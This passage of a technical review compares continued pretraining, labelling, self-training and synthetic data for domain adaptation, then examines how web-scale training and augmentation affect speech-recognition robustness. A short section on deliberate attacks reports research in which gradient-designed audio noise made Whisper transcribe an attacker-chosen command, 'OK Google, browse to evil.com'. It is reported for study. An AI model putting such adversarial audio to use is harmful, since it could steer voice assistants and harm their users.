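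A small classifier still makes sense when it has to process many texts cheaply or run on limited hardware. Stacey and Rei spent about $100 once to generate text, whereas a prompted model costs money for every input. The evidence favours training the small classifier on varied examples written by a large model and labelled by people or a reliable classifier.

Large models can also be trained on generated data. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on a fixed number of natural language inference examples and replaced some of them with generated examples from other domains. This improved out-of-distribution accuracy, and replacing fewer examples sometimes improved it more.

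## For a new domain, is it better to continue pretraining or to add labelled examples?

A developer who knows which domain a model will be used in can train it on text from that domain. There is often plenty of this text but few labels for it. The developer can continue pretraining on the unlabelled text, or turn some of it into labelled examples, by hand or by machine.

### Two stages of continued pretraining

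The standard recipe comes from Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started from RoBERTa Base and added one or both of these stages before fine-tuning:

1. In domain-adaptive pretraining, the model makes one pass through 11 to 48 gigabytes of text from the domain, filling in hidden words as it did in its original pretraining.
2. In task-adaptive pretraining, it does the same with the text of the task's own training set, ignoring the labels. Such sets are small, so the model goes through them 100 times, and the researchers hide different words each time.

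They tried this on two classification tasks in each of four domains. As a control, they also continued pretraining on text from an irrelevant domain, such as news for the computer science tasks. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

| Domain | Task | No extra stage | Irrelevant domain | Right domain | Task text | Domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
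| | Sentence roles in abstracts | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Computer science | Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| | Relations between terms | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| News | Extreme partisanship | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| | Topics | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| | Film sentiment | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

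Continued pretraining on domain text helped most in computer science and biomedicine, whose common words overlap least with RoBERTa's original pretraining text. Continued pretraining on irrelevant text lowered scores on five tasks but raised both computer science scores. More than half of the 3.5-point gain in classifying relations between computer science terms might therefore have come from extra training on almost any text.

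The largest differences come from tiny test sets. The citation task has 139 test items and the partisanship task has 65, so a single article changes the partisanship score by about 1.5 points. All eight tasks had labelled training data from the target domain. The results therefore show that continued pretraining helps a model learn a task within a domain, which is easier than transferring a classifier from one domain to another.

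The second stage doesn't transfer well between tasks. Pretraining on text from the sentence-role task and then fine-tuning on the chemicals and proteins task gave a score of 80.4, lower than with no extra stage. Domain-adaptive pretraining takes far more compute, but a developer can reuse the result for many tasks.

One further experiment kept only 500 of the sentence-role task's 180,000 labels and treated the remaining examples as unlabelled:

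| Text for continued pretraining | Size | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.3 |
| The 500 labelled examples | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 47 GB | 82.5 |
| All the task's text | 27 MB | 83.4 |
| Biomedical papers, then all the task's text | 47 GB | 83.8 |

Continued pretraining on a small amount of closely matched text worked slightly better than using a much larger amount of roughly matched text. Gururangan and colleagues point out that their 500-label model reached 95% of the score of a model trained on every label, but RoBERTa without the extra pretraining already reached 90%. Unlabelled text therefore closed about half of the gap, and closing the rest required more labels.

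### Spending a fixed budget

Reading and labelling compete for money, and Bai, Ritter and Xu (2021), in *Pre-train or Annotate?*, priced both. They paid students $13 an hour to mark names of things such as chemicals and equipment in scientific procedures, which came to about 60 cents per sentence for chemical patents. Continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on procedural text cost about $800. Pretraining a BERT-sized model from scratch cost $620. Whatever was left of the budget went on labels. The models could also use existing labels from a different kind of scientific text. These are some of the F1 scores:

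| Target text | Budget | Labels only (BERT Large) | Continued pretraining and labels | New model and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical patents | $700 | 93.3 | – | 91.1 |
| | $1,500 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| | $2,300 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Laboratory protocols | $700 | 73.2 | – | 72.4 |
| | $1,500 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| | $2,300 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 |

With $700, labelled examples were the better purchase. With more money, the model pretrained from scratch did best. Continued pretraining did slightly worse than labelled examples on patents and slightly better on protocols. The model pretrained from scratch may have done better than the continued one because it trained on more text, about 12 billion words compared with about 1 billion.

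Pretraining became worthwhile at a budget of about $1,085 for patents. For protocols, the threshold was $775 with existing labels from patents and $1,395 without them. When the two strategies tied overall on protocols, the pretrained model did better on names absent from its labelled data (57.2 against 55.8), while the model with more labels did better on names that both had seen in training (85.4 against 84.8). These differences are small, but they make sense, since a rare chemical can appear in unlabelled text long before an annotator labels an example of it.

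These prices are from 2021, and the comparison leaves out the developer's time. Pretraining compares more favourably when annotators are expensive or when its cost is spread across several tasks.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Self-training is the self-labelling method that earlier helped classifiers cope with newer text, often repeated for several rounds. The "student" that learns from one "teacher" model's labels becomes the teacher for the next round. Each student minimises

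Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + Σ ℓ(ŷⱼ, f(xⱼ)),

where ℓ is the loss, f is the student, the first sum covers the human labels y and the second covers the teacher's guesses ŷ. With 100 human labels and 60,000 guesses, the second sum can easily dominate, and the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, gave task-adaptive pretraining and five self-training methods the same labelled and unlabelled data. All used RoBERTa Base. The last column gives whichever self-training method scored highest on the test, which flatters self-training a little:

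| Dataset | Labels | Fine-tuning only | Task-adaptive pretraining | Best self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 94.4 |
| SST-2 | 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| News topics | 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Amazon | 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| Yahoo questions | 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

On IMDb, self-training with 20 labels matched a model trained on 23,000 labels. But on SST-2, four of the five methods scored 43 or less, far below plain fine-tuning. With 500 labels on the Yahoo task, self-training needed about 20,000 unlabelled questions just to match a model trained without them.

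Self-training failed completely when the labelled and unlabelled data came from different domains. The researchers trained models on 100 or 200 labelled examples from IMDb and unlabelled text from SST-2, then the reverse, and tested them on the domain without labels. The two self-training methods they tried scored 33, the same as a classifier that gives every review the same label. Task-adaptive pretraining with IMDb labels scored almost 90 on SST-2.

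This appears to contradict the results on changes over time, where self-labelling gave larger gains than continued pretraining, but the shift there was milder and the teacher had probably been trained on many more labels. Self-training can pass on what a good teacher has learned, so a developer should first test the teacher on a few target examples.

For question answering, a model can write labelled examples by reading a document from the target domain, writing a question and answering it from the text. This suits domains with many documents and no questions, but each document supports only a limited number of different questions. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that adding more generated question-answer pairs eventually stopped improving a model's recall of facts, as did adding more paraphrases.

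### Medical versions of large models

Newer models were trained on much more text than RoBERTa, quite possibly including the papers a developer would use for continued pretraining. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from, mostly versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

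Earlier comparisons had often used one prompt for both models, which can favour whichever model the prompt was written for. Jeong and colleagues instead tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples for each model and kept the best one on validation data. They counted a difference only if it was larger than chance would explain. These are the results across all pairs of models and datasets:

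| Questions about | Worked examples | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| | 3 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 0 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| | 3 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Many of the losses seem to come from badly formed answers. When the researchers forced models to pick one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on medical knowledge questions without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, but they still won only 16.9% of the time. Fine-tuning both models on each task gave the medical models an average advantage of 1.6 points on knowledge questions but no significant advantage on clinical notes.

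With no worked examples in the prompt, two medical models won on 75% and 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets. Both came from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their medical training data included conversations, so they may have learned more about how to answer questions than about medicine.

Most of the ten models had been trained on research papers, which don't look much like doctors' notes. An older study, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), found that a model trained on research papers did not beat much smaller models trained on clinical text. Unsuitable training text may therefore explain part of the disappointing record.

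Continued pretraining has done better where the general model had more to learn. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 5.1 billion words of German medical text from the web and trained three models on it. They then merged each adapted model with its original, for reasons explained below. These are average accuracies on German medical exams:

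| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The smaller models gained 6 to 7 points. The larger one gained 3, only about twice the standard error of its score. Prompts tuned to each model might reduce these gains. Even so, the pattern resembles the RoBERTa results, with larger gains where the original model had learned less.

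Doll and colleagues' follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), tracked eight Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters through the same kind of training. Preference scores, which came from a language model judging free-text answers, reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge exams took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference in speed could be chance (p = 0.06). Ratings of clarity and helpfulness also levelled off early, while those for factual accuracy kept improving. A partly trained model may therefore sound competent before it knows enough medicine, which would be a problem in a hospital.

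### Forgetting

Continued pretraining can also damage what a model already does well. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists weaker reasoning, lost general abilities and compromised safety among the symptoms. Average scores can hide this damage if a model starts getting some questions wrong while getting others right for the first time.

The usual remedy is replay, which worked for the models updated month by month on web pages. Jupiter-N's developers had access to their base model's original data, so they replayed some of it. They also replayed text that the unmodified model had generated, which is possible even when the original data are secret.

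Replay may help with the new task too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replaying general text made training up to 2.06 times as data-efficient on the target task. In its own experiments, replay couldn't make up for leaving the domain's text out of the original pretraining, which few developers can go back and change.

The German medical models used merging instead. If w₀ and w₁ are the original and adapted weights, treated as vectors with an angle θ between them, the merged weights are

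w(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · w₀ + sin(tθ) · w₁] / sin θ.

Setting t = 0 gives the original model, and t = 1 gives the adapted one. The developers chose different values of t for different layers. Merging restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions without further training, but the adapted models still mixed languages and gave longer answers.

### Turning a small corpus into a large one

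A company's manuals or a hospital's guidelines may contain far too little text for ordinary continued pretraining. Models usually need to meet a fact many times, in different forms, before they can recall it reliably. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, produced those forms with a method called EntiGraph:

1. A language model lists the important people, places and concepts in a document.
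2. For every pair and every group of three, it writes a new text about how they are related in that document.
3. The target model continues pretraining on all the new texts.

The number of combinations grows quickly. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. From 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens. Llama 3 8B then answered questions about the books without seeing them. Each doubling of the generated text raised its accuracy by about the same number of points. Simple paraphrasing stopped helping much sooner.

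By the end, training had improved the model 80% as much as giving it access to the source documents when it answered. Retrieval therefore still worked better than training alone. Combining them worked best, as retrieval with the trained model beat retrieval with the original one.

Later methods changed how the generator chooses what to write. In Active Reading, the generator devises study strategies for each document, and recall kept improving up to 4 billion generated words. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, including ones for key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers and difficult question-answer pairs. With equal amounts of generated text, it matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading at large scale. Methods that trained the generator with reinforcement learning did well with little text, but their output became repetitive as the amount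 grew.

These experiments all test recall of facts from particular documents. Training on many paraphrases of the same guideline won't teach a classifier how clinicians decide between two labels.

### A hospital with a million notes and 500 labels

Suppose a hospital wants to find notes that record a bad reaction to a drug. It has a million unlabelled notes, and clinicians have labelled another 500.

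The hospital first needs to be able to measure whether either method helps. If it keeps 200 labelled notes for testing and a model gets 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so the margin is about 5.5 points either way. The best gain from unlabelled text in the 500-label experiment on medical abstracts was 4.5 points, and the hospital could easily miss a gain that size. Comparing models on the same notes helps. Labelling another 500 notes for testing would also help, and at two minutes a note would take about 17 hours of a clinician's time.

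Drug reactions may also be rare. If 2% of notes record one, a random sample of 500 notes will contain about ten. The hospital should then search for likely cases to label for training, but keep a random sample for testing. Self-training is riskier here because Shi and colleagues tested it only on roughly balanced classes.

If the labels are sound, the abstracts experiment is the closest precedent for the next step. The hospital could continue pretraining a small model on its own notes, fine-tune it on the labels, and compare it with the same model fine-tuned without the extra pretraining. It should also try prompting a large model on its own computers, which keeps patient data inside the hospital. I expect the extra pretraining to help the small model more than the large one, but the published evidence on large models is mostly about research papers and exams, not a hospital's own notes.

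**Vocabulary mismatch** strengthens the case for continued pretraining. For example, the abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis in one department and mitral stenosis in another, and a model can learn from a million notes which words surround each meaning. Comparing the most common words in the notes with those in general text, as Gururangan and colleagues did, is a quick way to check for mismatch. The potential gain is even larger if the notes are in German and the model learned mostly from English.

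Under **label shift**, by contrast, the money should go on new labels. Suppose the 500 labels came from a hospital that counted suspected reactions, while this one counts only confirmed ones. Unlabelled notes carry information about p(x), but the hospitals differ in p(y | x). Continued pretraining can't resolve that difference, and self-training would apply the wrong rule to a million notes. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) notes that labelling practices differ even between departments such as cardiology and psychiatry. Changing the set of labels, for example by adding a new category of reaction, causes the same problem.

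For some tasks, existing records already contain the labels. If the hospital wanted to predict a reaction before it happened, later notes would often show whether the patient had one. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) turned completed patient records into questions of this kind. An open model with about 120 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these questions, did much better than it had with prompting alone and slightly better than GPT-5.

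**Compute** matters less for the training than one might fear. If a note averages 500 tokens, the archive has 500 million. A common estimate of training cost is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Continuing to pretrain RoBERTa Base, which has 125 million parameters, on 500 million tokens takes 3.75 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about an hour on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 64 times as much computation, or nearly three days on the same GPU. Both are practical, but 500 million tokens is well short of the 1.7 to 3.5 billion that the German models needed, so the larger model might learn little beyond the style of the notes.

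Pretraining a clinical model from scratch is harder to justify. The 2023 study of clinical models estimated that a small specialised model would have to process about 40 billion tokens, 80 times the hospital's whole archive, before its lower running costs offset the cost of pretraining.

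## Has large-scale speech training replaced acoustic augmentation?

Acoustic augmentation adds background noise to a recording, simulates room echo or changes the speed of the speech. SpecAugment, the most common method, hides random blocks of the spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. Augmentation is safer for speech than for text because adding noise to a recording doesn't change its transcript.

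OpenAI trained the original models of Whisper, its speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of web audio without augmentation. They still made far fewer errors on unfamiliar recordings than models trained on audiobooks. For English, scale seems to have replaced much of the robustness that simulated noise used to provide. The evidence is weaker for distant microphones and for languages with little training data.

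### Mixed datasets before Whisper

Narayanan, Misra and colleagues at Google had already combined large-scale training with acoustic augmentation in *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (2018). They pooled 162,000 hours of English speech, mostly from YouTube, with the rest from voice search, dictation, smart speakers and call centres, and randomly distorted recordings during training. A simulator placed the speaker and up to four noise sources in a virtual room, and other steps lowered the sample rate or applied MP3-style compression.

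Because they trained models with and without simulated noise, their word error rates show what it added to more varied data. None of these models had trained on the source of the telephone conversations:

| Training data | Simulated noise | Clean dictation | Noisy dictation | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and dictation (35,000 hours) | No | 7.7 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| | Yes | 7.8 | 12.3 | – |
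| All sources (162,000 hours) | No | 7.6 | 24.5 | 20.9 |
| | Yes | 8.4 | 15.5 | 22.3 |

On noisy dictation, adding the other sources lowered the error rate by 6 points, while adding simulated noise to the smaller dataset lowered it by 18 points. The test somewhat favoured augmentation because its noise came from the same kind of simulator, though with different rooms and sounds. On telephone conversations, the other sources cut errors by a third, but simulated noise made the full model slightly worse. Each method helped most with the conditions it had added to the training data.

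In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020), Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues trained models on public datasets of audiobooks, TED talks, read news, crowdsourced recordings and telephone calls, totalling about 4,500 hours. All of the models used SpecAugment. A model trained only on LibriSpeech, the audiobook dataset, had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test and 29.9% on the crowdsourced recordings of Common Voice. A model trained on all the datasets reduced the Common Voice error rate to 13.2%, but its training data included Common Voice, so this was no longer an out-of-distribution test.

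None of the models had been trained on CHiME-6, a set of conversations at home recorded with distant microphones. Models trained on a single dataset had error rates from 67.0% to 95.8% on it, and the model trained on the combined datasets had 56.9%. Further training with added noise and echo lowered that model's error rate to 51.7%. On the public benchmarks, the same augmentation changed the average error rate from 6.6% to 6.8%, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the benefit.

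Carefully transcribed speech is scarce, which limits this approach. SpeechStew, a 2021 mixture of seven existing datasets, contained 5,140 hours.

### How OpenAI built Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, turned to the transcripts that already accompany audio on the web. These vary widely in quality, so the researchers prepared them in several steps:

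1. They cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with its part of the transcript.
2. They removed transcripts that seemed to come from other speech recognisers, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. A model trained on these would learn the other recognisers' habits.
3. They checked that the spoken and written languages matched. Foreign speech with an English transcript became training data for translation.
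4. They trained an initial model, looked at the large sources on which it made many errors, and removed those with incomplete or misaligned transcripts.

Whisper's training data included about 438,000 hours of English, 117,000 hours in 96 other languages and 125,000 hours of speech translated into English. Whisper is a Transformer with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript. Radford and colleagues tested it zero-shot, without using the benchmarks' own training sets.

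OpenAI did not release the data, but an open replication shows how much such filtering matters. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million hours of English web audio. Their smallest model had an average error rate of 37.2% when they filtered the data only by language. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, a common fault of machine transcription, lowered it to 22.7%. Another filter compared each transcript with a machine-made one and dropped poor matches. This discarded more than half of the audio but lowered the error rate to 20.7%, so adding badly transcribed speech can evidently make a model worse.

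### The comparison with wav2vec 2.0

Whisper's reputation for robustness rests largely on a comparison between its Large V2 model and a version of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled audio before fine-tuning. The wav2vec model had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test, but very different results elsewhere. The table adds a model from NVIDIA that Radford and colleagues also tested, which learned from a mixture of existing datasets similar to SpeechStew:

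| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 | NVIDIA Conformer-CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers) | 35.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8 | 25.5 | 30.5 |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 | 39.9 |
| Average of all thirteen tests except LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

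Radford and colleagues report that Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average than wav2vec 2.0. This figure is the mean of thirteen reductions, ranging from 16.1% on LibriSpeech's harder test to 74.7% on a subset of Common Voice. Comparing the two models' average error rates instead gives a reduction of about 56%.

LibriSpeech was in-distribution for wav2vec 2.0 but not for Whisper, so matching the models by their LibriSpeech performance exaggerates Whisper's effective robustness, as happened with the image models described earlier. The difference in average error rates doesn't depend on using LibriSpeech as the reference.

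NVIDIA's result suggests that the comparison is stronger evidence of the weakness of training on audiobooks alone than of the need for 680,000 hours of speech. The NVIDIA model had a lower average error rate than Whisper, even though its training data was far less unusual. However, that data probably included speech from the same sources as several of the tests, which would have given the model an advantage.

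The scoring may also have helped Whisper. Before counting errors, Radford and colleagues standardised spelling, numbers and contractions with rules they had developed while inspecting Whisper's output. On three of the datasets, these rules lowered Whisper's error rate noticeably more than an independent set of rules did. Whisper's decoder may account for some of the remaining advantage, since it also learns which words tend to follow one another, and the wav2vec model had no such component.

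### Quantity and variety

Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on samples of the full dataset to measure the effect of its size. These are average error rates:

| Hours of training audio | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The first sixteenfold increase in training data lowered the English error rate by almost 20 points, and the final 12.5-fold increase lowered it by only one. Radford and colleagues suggest that the English error rate may have been close to the limit set by human accuracy. In a test on 25 recordings, the best professional transcription service had an error rate only 1.15 points lower than Whisper's. They also suggest that the model may have been too small, or not trained for long enough, to benefit from all the data.

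A random sample keeps roughly the same mix of sources as the whole, so this experiment changes the amount of data but barely changes its variety. It therefore can't show that variety made Whisper robust. But variety isn't enough by itself, since the model trained on 3,405 hours of mixed web audio still got nearly a third of English words wrong.

Ngo and colleagues came closer to testing variety. They trained models of the same size for the same total hours on either web audio or a collection of academic datasets. Web audio gave lower error rates after 113,000 and 226,000 hours. The difference shrank to 0.2 points after 452,000 hours, even though the model had to go through the academic collection four times.

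The academic collection included training data related to most of the test sets, which gave it an advantage. On CHiME-6 and CORAAL, for which it had no related data, the models trained on web audio made fewer errors. This supports the case for variety, but the two collections also differed in the length of their recordings and in how people had transcribed them.

OLMoASR is better evidence than Whisper that a recogniser can do well without augmentation. Its published training settings list none, and its best large model had an average word error rate of 12.6% on fourteen English tests, compared with 12.2% for the original Whisper Large. Ngo and colleagues didn't train a version with augmentation, so augmentation might still have improved the results.

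### The augmentation in Large V2

Radford and colleagues trained the original Whisper models without augmentation, relying on the variety of the data. The common claim that Whisper used no augmentation is true of those models but not of Large V2, the model in the headline comparison, which used SpecAugment. Large V2 also trained for 2.5 times as many passes through the data and used two other techniques against overfitting. Stochastic depth skips random layers of the network during training, and BPE dropout varies how the text is split into pieces.

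For English, the correction barely changes the conclusion. The original Large model had an average error rate of 12.9% on the thirteen tests and Large V2 averaged 12.8%, so the advantage over wav2vec 2.0 was already there without SpecAugment. Error rates on some individual tests changed more, falling from 19.4% to 16.2% on CORAAL and rising from 15.8% to 17.6% on CallHome, a set of telephone calls.

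Error rates fell more for other languages than for English. On Common Voice, the rate fell from 40.3% to 34.2% for Welsh, from 41.4% to 35.1% for Estonian and from 18.3% to 14.4% for Danish, compared with 10.1% to 9.4% for English. SpecAugment may have helped where data was scarce, but longer training could explain the same pattern. These scores can't separate the two effects because no version of Large V2 left out only SpecAugment.

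### Noise and room acoustics

Engineers measure background noise with the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of speech / power of noise),

in decibels. At 40 dB the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with fourteen models trained at least partly on LibriSpeech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, many of those models did better than Whisper, as one would expect on familiar data. When pub noise brought the ratio below 10 dB, Whisper did better than all fourteen.

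A comparison with WavLM, another pretrained speech model, bears more directly on augmentation. WavLM Base+ was trained on 94,000 hours of unlabelled speech with simulated noise and overlapping voices, while the English-only Whisper Base was trained on about 438,000 hours of transcribed speech with no augmentation. In *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations*, Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues (2023) froze both models and trained small classifiers on their internal features.

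In spoken-command recognition, added noise reduced accuracy by 0.7% with Whisper's features and 7.0% with WavLM's. Noise and echo together reduced accuracy by 9.7% with Whisper's and 25.3% with WavLM's. This suggests that enough transcribed web audio can substitute for simulated noise, although the models also differed in their training task and amount of training audio.

Echo remained a problem. Whisper's accuracy at recognising emotions fell by 41% when there was both noise and echo. Robust HuBERT, which was trained specifically to ignore differences between clean and noisy speech, was slightly better than Whisper at identifying a speaker's intention when there was only noise or only echo.

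Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested a wider range of conditions, including accents, special effects, real and simulated rooms, and deliberate attacks. The table shows how much each condition raised the error rate. All columns from "Accents" to "Average without attacks" are adjusted for difficulty, so that errors on mildly altered recordings count for more. The last column is in ordinary percentage points:

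| Model | Error rate on clean speech | Accents | Special effects | Room acoustics | Distant microphones | Average without attacks | Attack on each recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V2 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9.7 | 60.6 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

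Whisper was the most robust model on average to non-adversarial distortions. Canary, a newer NVIDIA model, was much more sensitive to echo and to changes in speed and pitch. SpecAugment doesn't simulate echo or changes in pitch, so Whisper's advantage on those more likely comes from training on web audio that already contained them. Whisper's errors increased less under distortion, but Canary and Parakeet, another NVIDIA model, made fewer errors on clean speech, so Whisper doesn't necessarily make fewer errors overall.

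Shah and colleagues found that robustness increased with model size across all the models they tested, while hours of training data had only a minor influence. This is weak evidence against scale, because counting hours treats audiobooks and varied web recordings as equivalent. The finding fits better with the idea that variety matters, since the wav2vec models did badly despite pretraining on up to 60,000 hours of speech. It is also consistent with the small gain from Whisper's last 600,000 hours.

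### Deliberate attacks

The models rank differently when an attacker alters the audio to cause errors (last column of the table). Wav2vec 2.0, the weakest of the four in ordinary conditions, was the least affected.

*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. With random noise as loud as the speech, the SpeechBrain model had an error rate of 89.1%, and an English-only Whisper model of similar size had 46.1%. Olivier and Raj then used each model's own gradients to design noise that would cause as many errors as possible. With this noise at less than a three-thousandth of the power of the speech, error rates were 75.9% for the SpeechBrain model, 67.2% for the English-only Whisper model and 75.4% for a multilingual Whisper model of the same size.

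Adversarial noise made Whisper transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker, "OK Google, browse to evil.com", for at least half of the recordings tested. These attacks required access to the model's weights and altered the audio file directly, so playing the same noise in a room might not work.

Whisper's language detector was even easier to attack. When slight noise made the model treat Armenian or Lithuanian as another language, its error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because extra words also count as errors. Languages with more training data were generally harder to disrupt.

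Adding random noise to recordings before transcription can partly defend against attacks. It reduced Whisper Base's error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised its error rate on ordinary recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%, which would be a serious drawback for most users.

### Accents and distant microphones

Large-scale training has helped a great deal with accents. On CORAAL, Whisper Large V2 had less than half the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, and it was the least affected by accented English in Speech Robust Bench. Whisper was also the only model to cope well with accented Spanish. Canary had the lowest error rate on clean Spanish, 3.2%, but accented speech raised it by about 205 percentage points.

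The gap between near and distant microphones has been more persistent. The AMI recordings allow a fairly direct comparison because they cover the same meetings with both. Whisper Large V2 had an error rate of 16.9% with headset microphones and 36.4% with a distant one. Ngo and colleagues report 16.0% and 34.2% for the later Whisper Large V3, so it did little to close the gap.

Simulated rooms seem most likely to remain useful here. Likhomanenko and colleagues gained 5 points on CHiME-6 by adding noise and echo to the training audio of a model that had already trained on several datasets. But that model had trained on less than 1% as much audio as Whisper, so the same augmentation might add less to a model trained on more audio.

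### Languages with little data

Whisper's accuracy in a language depends strongly on how much transcribed speech in that language it trained on. Radford and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the error rate and the number of hours, and found that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in data. If h is the number of hours, this means

error rate = c · h^(−1/4),

because 16^(−1/4) = 1/2. A language with 100 hours and an error rate of 40% would therefore need about 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 hours to reach 10%. Most of Whisper's languages had fewer than 1,000.

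The line compares different languages, so adding data for one language might not have exactly this effect. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours of training data predicted, perhaps because they are distant from the European languages that dominate the data, or because its tokenizer suits them poorly. Hour counts can also be misleading. Whisper's data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech that the language detector had mislabelled.

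Masking or distorting a few recordings can't supply the missing words and speakers. The usual solution is to fine-tune a multilingual model on whatever transcribed speech is available. A 2026 paper on Assamese, *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models*, cites earlier work that found significant improvements for African languages with less than 15 hours of speech. It also cites a study that found practical performance at 50 hours or more, with further gains up to 200. The paper itself combines SpecAugment with real recordings that the standard training set leaves out.

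### How much augmentation adds to fine-tuning

Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026), in *Wav2Aug*, ran controlled comparisons with and without SpecAugment. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, switched off all other augmentation and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the better of two SpecAugment settings:

| Model and training data | No augmentation | SpecAugment | Relative reduction |
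|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, fine-tuned on 54 hours of Arabic | 20.4 | 19.1 | 6% |
| Conformer, 1,000 hours of German | 11.4 | 7.3 | 36% |
| Branchformer, about 200 hours of TED talks | 10.2 | 8.2 | 20% |
| Transformer, about 170 hours of Mandarin (character errors) | 6.9 | 5.8 | 16% |
| CRDNN, 5 hours of English (phoneme errors) | 16.4 | 15.2 | 7% |

Whisper was the only one of these models with large-scale pretraining, and it had the smallest relative gain. This resembles the results for text, where general-purpose augmentation helped pretrained models less. The pattern is only suggestive, though. The languages and amounts of data also differed, and the model trained on 5 hours of English gained hardly more than Whisper. The tests were also in-distribution, so they don't measure robustness to distribution shift.

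Wav2Aug applies two random changes to each batch, such as added noise, missing frequencies or a different speed. Whisper had an error rate of 19.6% on Arabic with Wav2Aug, so the wider range of distortions was no better than SpecAugment. Wav2Aug was more useful for tasks other than transcription, such as identifying the spoken language.

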